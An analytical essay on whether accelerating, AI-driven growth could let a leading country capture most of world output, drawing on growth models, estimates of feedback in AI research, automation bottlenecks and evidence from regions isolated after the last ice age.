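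Stronger feedback still helps the leader get there sooner and with far less total growth. The leader's economy has to become about 200 times larger with φ = 1, but 166,000 times larger with φ = 0.25, in which case it would very likely run out of energy or land first. This makes weak feedback a more serious problem for the argument than the doubling times suggest. Even if a country's growth accelerates with size, the country could reach its physical limits while its lead is still modest.

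### Why output never becomes infinite

Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), their equation was more accurate than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s, but population began to fall below its predictions around 1993. The equation failed because it didn't account for people choosing to have fewer children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

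Roodman discusses what an equation for output leaves out, including time. The calculus assumes that a country reinvests its output continuously and puts every invention to use at once, but real factories and inventions take months or years. These delays matter little when an economy grows 1% a year, but a great deal when it grows 1% an hour. Roodman's four-input economy moves in steps, so it never reaches infinity, although one more generation would take it from 1,764 to over three million.

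The model also leaves out that people change how much they save and invest when their circumstances change radically, and that the sun and the earth's interior supply only so much energy. Roodman ran a simulation in which production uses up a stock of natural resources that slowly replenishes itself. Growth accelerated as before, but then the stock collapsed and output fell to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because people would respond to the shortage. Still, the simulation shows that an economy can follow the accelerating rule for a long time without output ever becoming infinite.

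The end date is therefore a poor forecast, but the argument about leads does not depend on it. In the example with φ = 1, the leader has 86% of the combined output when it is growing at 30% a year, and 93% when it is growing at 75%. How large the leader's share becomes depends on how high the growth rate climbs before something stops it.

### What a ceiling does to the lead

Growth might stop accelerating because it reaches a maximum rate, for instance if factories cannot build copies of themselves any faster. The leader reaches this rate first and continues to pull away until the laggard reaches it too. The ratio of the leader's output to the laggard's then stays at e^(maximum rate × lag). With Davidson's 14-year lag, the leader ends up with 67% of their combined output if the maximum rate is 5% a year, 80% if it is 10%, and over 99% if it is 35%, at which output doubles every two years.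 With a six-month lag and the same 35% maximum, the leader ends up with only 54%.

These shares last as long as growth continues, but a shared maximum level of output eventually erases the lead. Suppose that in the example with φ = 1 neither country can produce more than 15,000. The leader reaches that limit in year 33, when it has 98% of the combined output. The laggard keeps growing and reaches it in year 50, making the two equal again. The leader's share stays above 90% from about year 31 to year 47, then falls to 50% in under three years. The laggard catches up as abruptly as it fell behind because it goes through the same explosive growth as the leader, but later.

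A lead that consists only of time therefore disappears once growth ends. Davidson accepts that a leader would stop growing when it reached the limits of technology, and that other countries would then catch up unless it had used its lead to acquire something they could not, such as the resources of the solar system. If a country's maximum output depends on its land, minerals or energy, final shares of output would follow the distribution of those resources, and a large country that started late could overtake a small one that started early.

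A temporary lead could still matter. A country that produced more than 90% of the world's output for sixteen years would have plenty of time to arm, buy foreign assets or claim territory. But its lasting position would then depend on those actions, not on growth alone.

### What world history shows about separate countries

The best evidence that growth has accelerated as economies got larger comes from the world as a whole. In an earlier study, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson notes that world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took over six thousand years, and the second took about five hundred.

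Roodman fitted the accelerating equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added terms for depreciation and random shocks, so the model produces a range of possible histories. In one simulated history, output explodes before 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE. The best-fitting feedback strength is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years. Other reasonable treatments of the data give medians between 2041 and 2060.

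The model fits the past two centuries less well, as Roodman's own tests show. When he fitted it only to earlier data, world output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the predictions, and since 1990 it has been unusually low. The formula for the end date gives a rough idea of the recent shortfall. For output to become infinite 28 years after 2019 with φ = 0.55, the world economy should already have been growing by about 6.5% a year, but it had doubled since 2000, which is 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate, the same φ puts the end date in the late 2060s.

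Even a perfect fit to world totals would not show that large countries outgrow small ones. Suppose that ideas spread everywhere at once, so that each country's growth rate depends on world output, W, instead of its own output. Every country then grows at the rate a × W^φ, and no country's share of world output changes. Adding up all the countries gives dW/dt = a × W^(1+φ), which is the accelerating part of the equation that Roodman fitted.

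Roodman assumes a single global production process, and his explanation of the acceleration suggests that ideas are shared. In the Open Philanthropy article, he quotes Thomas Jefferson's comparison of an idea to a candle flame, which can light another candle without dimming. He thinks this property of ideas is probably central to the long-run acceleration. If so, growth has accelerated because of copying that Davidson's closed economies rule out.

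Roodman considered fitting the model to separate continents before 1500, when they had little contact, but judged the data too thin. Eurasia dominates the world total, and the series for the Americas is short and uncertain. He came closest to testing a single country when he fitted the model to French output per person, which he used as a stand-in for the technological frontier. The model fits that series badly. When simulated from 10,000 BCE, its median path becomes infinite by 6600 BCE. Even a good fit wouldn't show whether a larger France would have grown faster, because the series measures output per person and not the size of the French economy.

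Modern national growth doesn't support the rule either. The United States had the largest economy in 1950, and other countries then gained on it. But those countries were trading with it and adopting its technology. The rule is about closed economies, so evidence for it has to come from places that had no contact with one another.

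## How strong the feedback must be

Machines building more machines alone gives only exponential growth. For the growth rate to rise, technology also has to keep improving, and fast enough to make up for each improvement being harder than the last.

### Machines that build machines

Suppose machines do all the work of production. If K is the value of the machines and A is the output that each dollar's worth yields in a year, output is A × K. The economy invests a fraction s of its output in new machines, and a fraction d of the old ones wears out each year. Then

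growth rate = s × A − d

If output rises in proportion to the number of machines, a country's growth rate doesn't depend on how many machines it has. Suppose machines worth $3 trillion produce $1 trillion a year, the country invests 30% of its output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. It then grows by 5% a year. A country with ten times as many machines builds ten times as many new ones, so it also grows by 5%.

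A country that saves and invests more of its output would grow faster. At 45%, it would grow by 10% a year, but a small country could save that much as easily as a large one.

If better robots tripled the output of each machine, the country that invests 30% would grow at a steady 25% a year until technology improved again.

### Machines that do research

The economist Charles Jones proposed the standard equation for research in 1995. If A is the level of technology and R is research effort,

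speed of improvement = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant c sets how productive research is overall. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the researchers raises the speed of progress by only 74%. The exponent β (beta), which is positive, allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing the speed of progress by A gives technology's growth rate, c × R^λ ÷ A^β, which falls as technology improves unless research effort keeps rising. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from agriculture to semiconductors fit this pattern, with steady progress taking ever more research.

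Better AI software changes the equation because it gets more research out of the same chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the substitution. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the stock of chips, so that research effort is C × A. Technology's growth rate becomes

growth rate = c × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Growth now accelerates if λ is larger than β. Researchers call the ratio λ ÷ β the returns to research effort, or r. Roughly, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is 2, one doubling of research quadruples the AI workforce, which finishes the next doubling sooner. If r is 0.5, the workforce grows by only 41%, and the next doubling takes longer.

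Size matters in this equation, unlike in the one for machines. A country with more chips improves its software faster, as long as each country relies on its own discoveries.

Ord points out that the equation accounts for more AI workers but not smarter ones, so he regards it as something of a lower bound. He also shows that growth can accelerate without heading for infinity. It would head for infinity only if each round of improvement took less time than the last, until rounds took almost no time. At present, a single training run can take three months or more.

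### Several kinds of research at once

Software is only one field of research. Better software helps engineers design better chips, which can then run more software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors in which progress and automation in one make research in the others more productive. They combine this technological loop with an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, in their term, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

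The exact condition uses a table showing the percentage by which each sector's speed of improvement rises when the technology of any one sector, including its own, rises by 1%. Growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly all the feedback loops together amplify a rise in technology, is above 1.

Take a made-up example with two sectors, software and chips. Suppose 1% better software speeds up software improvement by 0.7%, and the same holds for chips. Each sector's growth would slow down on its own, because its speed of improvement rises by less than its level. Now suppose that 1% better software also speeds up chip improvement by 0.4%, and 1% better chips do the same for software. If both technologies improve by 1%, each sector's speed of improvement rises by 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1%, so growth accelerates. This requires each sector to help the other. If better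 software sped up chip improvement but better chips did nothing for software, the eigenvalue would fall from 1.1 to 0.7.

The economic loop further reduces how strong the technological loop must be for growth to accelerate. Suppose that a fixed fraction of output goes to research, and that production combines machines with inputs whose supply is fixed, such as land, which have a weight of θ (theta) in production. The technological loop has strength r. The economic loop has strength 1 − θ, because 1% more machines raises output by (1 − θ)%. Growth accelerates if the two strengths add up to more than 1, that is, if r is larger than θ.

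| What machines do | What stays fixed | When growth accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| All production | Technology | Never |
| All software research | Chips | r above 1 |
| All production and research | Inputs with weight θ | r above θ |

For growth to accelerate, a doubling of research effort has to improve technology by only about 7% if land and minerals have a weight of 0.1. The threshold rises to about 52% if human workers are still needed and inputs that cannot be multiplied have a weight of 0.6. For software research on a fixed stock of chips, a doubling of effort has to improve software by 100%. A fully automated economy could therefore accelerate even if progress from AI research alone would slow down, because the machines already keep growth going at a constant rate and any lasting improvement in technology raises that rate.

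Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research, together with just 5% automation in the other sectors, produces a singularity (the point at which the equations give infinite output) within six years. Full automation of software research is a large assumption, even with so little automation elsewhere, because it means that no part of the work, including choosing what to investigate, requires a person.

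### Tasks that machines cannot do

The weight θ can change. When machines become abundant and another input stays scarce, the scarce input tends to take a growing share of income, and each additional machine adds less. This is the basis of the main economic objection to explosive growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, connect it to economist William Baumol's "cost disease". Growth may be limited by whatever is essential but hard to improve, however good an economy becomes at everything else.

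Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a chain of tasks, all of them essential. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, even infinite output of most tasks leaves total output finite. Suppose σ is 0.5 and machines do 90% of the tasks at no cost and without limit, while people do the rest. Output rises tenfold, or a hundredfold if all the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. After that, it grows only as fast as people get better at those tasks or machines take over more of them.

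Jones and Tonetti estimate that, in the tasks they study, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers. They also estimate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in the American private business sector through 2023 would not have happened. Past growth therefore came mainly from moving more tasks to machines, and much less from improving machines at tasks they already did.

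They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth accelerates, but only to 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite, but not until around 2060. In their model, this explosion happens only when machines take over the last human tasks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly argues that growth cannot speed up until the vast majority of the weak links are gone.

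These forecasts rest on shaky measurements. Jones and Tonetti identified which tasks machines took over in each year by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that the numbers in their preliminary draft may change. The contrast between their two scenarios, which shows how much depends on the speed of automation, is probably more reliable than either date.

Davidson and colleagues reply that, in their model, bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if machines take over new tasks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a way to calculate how fast that is for AI research. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks always remain for people, but their share keeps shrinking. With σ at 0.61, as in the paper's calibration, halving the share that only people can do raises the maximum possible research output nearly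 sixfold. For progress to accelerate, that maximum has to at least double whenever the total amount of research doubles, so each doubling of research has to remove about a quarter of the remaining human tasks.

Despite their different headline results, both sides accept that scarce human tasks slow growth and that growth explodes if machines take over those tasks quickly. They disagree about whether past automation is a good guide to the speed of AI automation. The past century of automation, from tractors to spreadsheets, is weak evidence about systems that can learn new office work in months, but a system that writes software well can't necessarily repair roofs or run a hospital ward. Automation could therefore reach the speed needed for explosive growth in AI research long before it does so across the whole economy.

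Bottlenecks also matter less for national shares than for growth rates. In the example above, output stops at a hundred times its starting level. If one country with a quarter of world output made that gain while the others made none, it would produce about 97% of the world's output. Even a tenfold gain would give it 77%. These figures describe an extreme case, since they require unlimited machine output in nine tenths of all work. But a country could outgrow the rest through a large, one-time gain even if growth cannot accelerate forever.

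### How strong the loops in AI research are now

Researchers can currently measure the new loop only in AI research, and most of the estimates concern software improvement on a fixed stock of chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence and takes its main figures from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Their central estimates of r in three subfields of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

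The condition about other bottlenecks could easily fail. Researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and small experiments may not reveal what works at the largest scale. Nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion, according to Chan and colleagues.

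Tadepalli's estimates are less favourable. He separates efficiency, meaning how much research a chip yields on tasks AI can already do, from capability, meaning the share of tasks AI can do. Progress accelerates only if the returns on both are above 1. If capability doesn't improve, the work left to people limits progress, and no number of weak AI researchers can replace a good one. If efficiency doesn't improve, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

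Tadepalli measures capability using tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The tests measure how long a task an AI model can complete in half of its attempts. That length has doubled every four to seven months. He combines this trend with an assumption about how many research tasks take people hours, weeks or longer.

| Returns in AI research | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
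| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Progress accelerates in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which draw each uncertain number at random from its plausible range. It accelerates in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about that rate. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, which makes the 49% somewhat too high.

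Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop sustains itself now, while people still do much of the research. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself only if the product is above 1.

- The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and the chips used for experiments, which gives a return of about 1.
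- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, for each unit rise in the natural logarithm of efficiency. Doubling efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points.
- The response of research to capability is the percentage by which one more point on the index raises research productivity. Almost no direct evidence exists for this.

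For the product to be above 1, each point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive. The paper compares this with the productivity gain between two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Anthropic staff surveyed for an April 2026 report said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

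Even fourfold is very likely too high, according to the paper, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which works out to only 2 to 4% a point. Speeding up engineers also raises research output by a smaller percentage, because research needs chips as well.

The conclusion is sensitive to the first quantity, however. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has software efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7% a point, which a true fourfold gain would pass but a twofold gain would not. The return could also be lower. OpenAI reported that the share of its research chips used for internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the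 return is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

The loop is probably getting stronger, as the authors say. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Most of that rise came after the survey behind the fourfold figure. The companies have better data, which would help a great deal in estimating the loop's strength. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency grows, how they divide spending among staff, data and chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

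Even a self-sustaining loop in AI research might do little for a country's GDP at first. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making code run faster, from the broad ones the rest of the economy needs. Progress in narrow capabilities can accelerate without progress in broad ones, because a computer can check in seconds whether code runs faster, while most other work gives slower and less clear feedback. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

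### Loops that cross borders

These models leave out which country the research and the machines are in, but the location of each input affects national shares of output.

A power station, a factory or a robot works in one place at a time, so the loop in which machines build machines is largely domestic. But this loop does not give a large country a higher growth rate than a small one. Size helps through research, because a larger economy can put more resources into finding designs, and one good design improves every machine that uses it. The advantage of size therefore depends on designs, which cross borders more easily than any other input because every country can use the same design at once.

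Other inputs are partly national and partly international. A data centre stands in one country, but its chips come from a supply chain that spans several. AI companies pay for new chips with money from investors and customers who may live anywhere. Anyone can get text from the internet, but a factory's records of its own mistakes are usually private.

A loop can also depend on two countries. In the example with software and chips, suppose one country does all the software research and another does all the chip research. Progress accelerates while they share, but if they stop, each has a feedback of 0.7 and progress slows in both.

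If every country uses the same technology, progress anywhere raises growth everywhere. If world research doubles the output of each machine, growth rises from 5% to 15% in the country that invests 30% of its output, and from 10% to 25% in the country that invests 45%. The gap between them widens from five points to ten, regardless of how many machines each country has. Shared technology can therefore increase a lead, but the leader is the country that invests the largest share of its output, which may not be the largest country.

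Real countries draw on both their own discoveries and the world's. A simple rule that allows for this is

growth rate = a × Y^h × W^w

where Y is the country's own output, W is world output, h is the strength of home feedback and w the strength of world feedback. Dividing the leader's growth rate by the laggard's cancels both a and W. What remains is the ratio of their outputs raised to the power h. If the leader is 1.5 times as large and h is 1, it grows 50% faster than the laggard, for example at 3% instead of 2%. If h is 0.1, it grows only 4% faster, for example at 2.08% instead of 2%. If h is zero, they grow at the same rate, however large w is.

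The table shows how much both economies must grow before a leader that starts 1.5 times as large has 90% of their combined output.

| Home feedback h | Growth of the laggard's output | Growth of the leader's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.5 | 13-fold | 79-fold |
| 0.25 | 370-fold | 2,200-fold |
| 0.1 | 9 million-fold | 55 million-fold |
| 0 | The leader never reaches 90% | The leader never reaches 90% |

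The table omits world feedback because it affects only how long the growth takes. If world feedback is strong and home feedback is weak, every country could grow explosively until it reaches the limits of its land and energy, while keeping almost the same share of world output.

AI research may be a partial exception for a while. Companies keep much of their software secret, and they can use a better AI system to develop the next one almost immediately, whereas new chips require factories that take years to build. If a software loop produces several years of progress in a few months, the home country will have gained most of the benefit of its discoveries by the time they reach rivals a year later. During that period h could be high in software even if it is low in everything else.

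Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for the world economy corresponds roughly to the sum of h and w, so it does not show how large h is.

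## Isolated regions as evidence that size speeds growth

World totals can't show whether size causes growth, because they describe only one economy. Growth sped up as that economy got larger, but it could have sped up over the same millennia for some other reason. Telling the two apart requires comparing several economies of different sizes that had no chance to learn from one another.

At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BCE, melting polar ice raised sea levels and flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. These regions then had almost no contact with each other until the voyages of Columbus and later Europeans. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) uses this isolation to test whether larger populations make faster technological progress.

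### From more people to more ideas

Kremer assumes that each person is equally likely to invent something regardless of population size. Two million people then make twice as many inventions as one million, and all two million can use each invention. Technology's growth rate is therefore proportional to population.

He combines this with Thomas Malthus's argument that population grows whenever income per person rises above subsistence, until income falls back. Before modern times, better technology therefore made populations larger rather than richer, and larger populations had more ideas. The result is the accelerating growth equation with φ = 1 and population in place of output. Davidson explains in his 2021 study that this loop stopped working around 1880, when people began having fewer children as they grew richer, and he argues that AI could restart it.

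If the separated regions began with the same technology and population density, the region with the most land would have had the most people. Its people should therefore have invented fastest, and it should have ended up with the best technology and the densest population. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, land area would not have affected either outcome.

| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², c. 1500 | Technology, c. 1500 |
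|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 | Farming, cities, elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | Hunting and gathering without any of these, or bone tools |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | None, as the last inhabitants had died out |

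(Kremer's text gives Flinders Island 680 square kilometres and his table ten times that, but it is the smallest either way.)

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the two orders would match by chance one time in 24 for the four inhabited regions, and one time in 120 for all five. The order by density is less clear, because the range for Tasmania includes Australia's figure. Kremer points out that more than half of Australia is desert, so Tasmania was probably less densely populated than Australia relative to the quality of its land.

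The Old World's share of the five regions' population did rise. It has about 65% of their land, so if people were spread evenly at first, it started with about 65% of the population. By 1500 it had 97%. But this took 11,500 years, during which its population grew only about 0.02 percentage points a year faster than that of the other regions combined, and on that assumption it already had a majority at the start.

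### How well the numbers fit

Kremer also tried to predict the densities themselves. He assumed that every region started at 0.03 people per square kilometre, the estimated world average in 10,000 BCE, and chose the productivity of inventors so that the Old World reached its actual density in 1500. The equation then gives reasonable densities of 0.031 for Tasmania and 0.034 for Australia. For the Americas it gives 0.056, less than a sixth of the estimated 0.36. That estimate is at the low end of the published range, and a higher one would make the error larger. The prediction rises to about 0.2 if Kremer assumes a larger population in 10,000 BCE and treats sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region.

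The fit for the Old World is also weak evidence. With Kremer's chosen productivity, its population would have been growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500, when world population was actually growing by about 0.25%, and would have become infinite around 1573. The equation reaches the right density in 1500 only because it is so close to the date when population becomes infinite. Kremer acknowledges that the calibration requires more productive inventors than his estimates from world population history suggest, and he calls its assumptions heroic. The order of the regions is better evidence than the size of the gaps between them.

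### Crops, animals and climate

Luck would produce this order only one time in 24, so it is an unlikely explanation, but other causes that happen to favour larger regions could also have produced it. Jared Diamond argues that the Old World's advantage came largely from its plants and animals. *Western Reversal Since the Neolithic*, a paper on the long-run effects of early agriculture, dates farming in the Fertile Crescent in the Middle East to about 12,000 years ago, earlier than anywhere else. It summarises Diamond's explanation, which is that the region had better wild species to domesticate. The seas rose at roughly the same time, so this head start can't have come from thousands of years of separate invention by a larger population.

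*Another, Simpler Look*, a critique of later tests of Diamond's theory, lists the other advantages in his account, including climate, continents whose shape lets crops and techniques spread, and geographical size. A large continent is likely to have more useful species as well as more inventors. Either could speed growth, and five regions are too few to separate the two effects. Only the effect of inventors is relevant to AI, because a country doesn't gain more useful species by building more artificial researchers.

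The Americas had over six times the population that Kremer's equation predicts, which suggests that population size was not the main influence on growth. The Americas had crops worth farming, while Australia's people remained hunter-gatherers.

### Did Tasmania invent too little or forget too much?

Tasmania is the most striking case in Kremer's comparison. Diamond's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, a Discover article that Kremer used for part of his account of the island, describes its isolation as the longest known in human history. Tasmanians not only fell behind but also lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools.

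The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation in 2004. In his model, each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most learners do worse than the person they copy, but a few do as well or better. A large population will probably include one of these few, but a small one may not, in which case the best available skill declines from one generation to the next. Henrich concluded that Tasmania's population, about 4,000 in the eighteenth century, had at some point become too small to pass on complex skills, according to the journalist Michael Balter, quoted in Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012).

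Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, object that this result depends on everyone copying the most skilled person. In simulations where children learn only from a parent of the same sex, or where people copy whatever is most common, population size has no effect on skill. Studies of small-scale societies suggest that parents do most of the teaching. People can also make up for the loss of a gifted teacher by practising more.

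Critics also dispute that Tasmanian technology declined overall. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) cites an archaeological review which found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes. Kremer, too, thinks they probably invented a crude boat about 4,000 years ago.

Neither side's account is much evidence about nations. If Henrich is right, a population of a few thousand can be too small to maintain its skills, but it doesn't follow that a country of a billion people invents faster than one of 300 million. If his critics are right, population size may not explain Tasmania at all. Without Tasmania and Flinders Island, Kremer's test has only three regions left, which would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

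### Toolkits on islands and elsewhere

Anthropologists have looked for the same effect in larger samples by counting tools. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd counted the fishing tools that ten Pacific island groups used around the time of early European contact, and the working parts in each tool. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, and a baited bamboo crab trap has 16, according to the science writer Matt Ridley. Island groups with more people had more tools and more parts per tool.

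In 2005, an earlier study by Mark Collard and co-authors found no such effect in 20 hunter-gatherer groups from around the world. The risk of running out of food, which they estimated from temperature and plant growth, predicted toolkits better than population size did. Kline and Boyd replied that the population figures ignored contact between groups, which matters because a small group with many neighbours can draw on their ideas.

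Collard, Ruttle and colleagues then tested 40 farming and herding societies and this time found an effect. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), they report that population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39% of the variation in their total number of parts. Rainfall and temperature did not explain the relationship. These population figures also ignored contact between groups, so the researchers doubt that contact explains the earlier failure to find an effect. They suggest instead that food risk matters more to hunter-gatherers, that small groups share information better, or that population size matters only above about 12,000 people, the size of the largest hunter-gatherer group in the 2005 sample.

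The wider evidence leans against a general effect of population size. *Expanding the causal menu*, a 2024 review, quotes Collard and co-authors as finding that more than two thirds of the tests to date do not support the population hypothesis. Read (2012), in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, rejects it for Oceania as well as for Tasmania and the Arctic. In the paper-plane experiment in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people who could copy from only one other person improved their planes' flight distance over successive rounds, while those who could copy from two or four did not. The larger groups may have had too many designs to remember. The experiment is weak evidence about whole societies, where different specialists can remember different designs.

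Even the favourable toolkit studies are weaker evidence than Davidson's argument requires. They compare how many tools each society had at one time, not how quickly it was adding new ones. If people forget old tools as fast as they invent new ones, a larger society could have a permanently larger toolkit without its technology growing any faster. That kind of advantage would not make a leading country pull further ahead.

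### China, India and Europe

The regions within the Old World show what happened when large populations were in contact with each other. Kremer's population figures, in millions, come mostly from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones.

| Region | 200 BCE | 1200 | 1500 | 1750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 42 | 115 | 110 | 225 |
| India | 31 | 86 | 105 | 175 |
| Europe | 26 | 58 | 81 | 140 |

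If each region had relied on its own inventors, and they had been equally productive everywhere, one divided by population would have fallen by the same amount in each region. Europe's growth from 26 million to 58 million over the 1,400 years to 1200 would then imply 386 million people in China by 1200, more than three times the actual number. The same calculation gives 91 million for India, close to the actual 86 million. But the populations of China and India both grew by a factor of about 2.7 or 2.8, even though China began with a third more people. These figures fit shared technology better than separate invention in each region, though early population estimates are too rough to prove it.

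Kremer finds that population growth rose with population in each of the three regions. This would also happen if the regions all drew on the same ideas, because their populations rose together.

The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, even though China had 60% more people than Europe in 1750. The economists Ashraf and Galor note that Asian civilisations were also well ahead of Europe in wealth and knowledge around the year 1000. Kremer reasonably answers that income and institutions affect how much research each person does, and that over centuries these differences can outweigh population. This defends his account of the very long run, but it makes population size a poor guide to which of two modern countries will grow faster.

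### Why nations are not isolated regions

Kremer's test supports only the claim that differences in scale can probably produce very large differences in technology and population when regions have almost no contact for thousands of years. He declines to extend this claim to modern countries. If technology can spread between countries, even after a long delay, his equation doesn't imply that more populous countries grow faster. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but is richer because it has the skills and institutions to use inventions from around the world.

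Britain fell behind the continent after rising seas separated the two around 5500 BCE. Immigrants brought farming around 4000 BCE and metalworking around 2300 BCE. When Britain later industrialised, however, it was trading with much of the world and using inventions from many countries.

Modern countries constantly exchange goods, publications and people, so they aren't isolated unless someone cuts them off. Evidence from isolated regions also can't show how much a connected country gains from its own size. In a region without contact, home output and world output are the same, so the test measures home and world feedback together, while Davidson's argument depends on home feedback alone.

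Faster growth could, however, shorten the isolation needed for a region to fall far behind. The Old World's population doubled about seven times in the 11,500 years before 1500. An economy that doubled every two years would double as many times in about 15 years. If scale worked as Kremer assumes, a smaller rival cut off for that long could fall as far behind as the Americas did, but only if it were cut off almost as completely.

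## From a lead in AI to a majority of productive capital

The leading AI country would probably be ahead by months or a few years, and at first only in cognitive work. To produce most of the world's output, it would also need factories, robots and power stations, most of which are now in other countries.

### What unlimited thinking adds

Economists call inputs complements when each is more useful with more of the other. Robot designs and factories are an example, since a design is worth little without a factory to build the robot. Davidson describes machine thinking as strongly complementary to manual labour, physical capital and raw materials, so when machine thinking is abundant, shortages of these other inputs soon limit output.

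How much that shortage matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and physical inputs. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1% fall in the price of thinking relative to physical inputs leads firms to use only 0.5% more thinking per unit of physical input.

If the elasticity is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weights in production, output follows a simple formula. T is the amount of thinking and P the amount of physical inputs, and both start at 1:

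output = 1 ÷ (0.5/T + 0.5/P)

As thinking increases, 0.5/T shrinks towards zero. But 0.5/P stays at 0.5, so output can never more than double. The table shows the effect for a country that starts with 25% of world output while other countries gain nothing.

| Amount of thinking | Output | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1 | 25% |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 31% |
| 4 times | 1.6 | 35% |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 38% |
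| 100 times | 1.98 | 40% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 40% |

To produce half of world output, the country would have to triple its own output, and even unlimited thinking would not be enough to do that alone. It would also need 50% more physical inputs, or 76% more if its thinking had increased only tenfold.

The limit depends heavily on the elasticity. Unlimited thinking would raise output by only 26% if the elasticity were 0.25, but would multiply it by eight if the elasticity were 0.75. Output would triple at an elasticity of about 0.61. Nobody has measured this elasticity in an economy with abundant machine thinking, because no such economy exists. The limit also depends on the weight given to thinking. With a weight of two thirds, roughly labour's whole share of income, output could triple even at an elasticity of 0.5, but that weight treats all labour as thinking, including the physical work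 in bricklaying and nursing.

The formula also holds technology fixed. AI would design better machines, which has the same effect as adding physical inputs, and would direct the construction of more machines. The limit therefore describes the first few years better than the long run, though even in the long run a better machine adds to output only once it is built.

Davidson expects most of that building to happen outside the United States, even if American companies have a large lead in AI, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. Workers in German factories, for example, would build robots with instructions from American AI systems, and those robots would build the next generation there.

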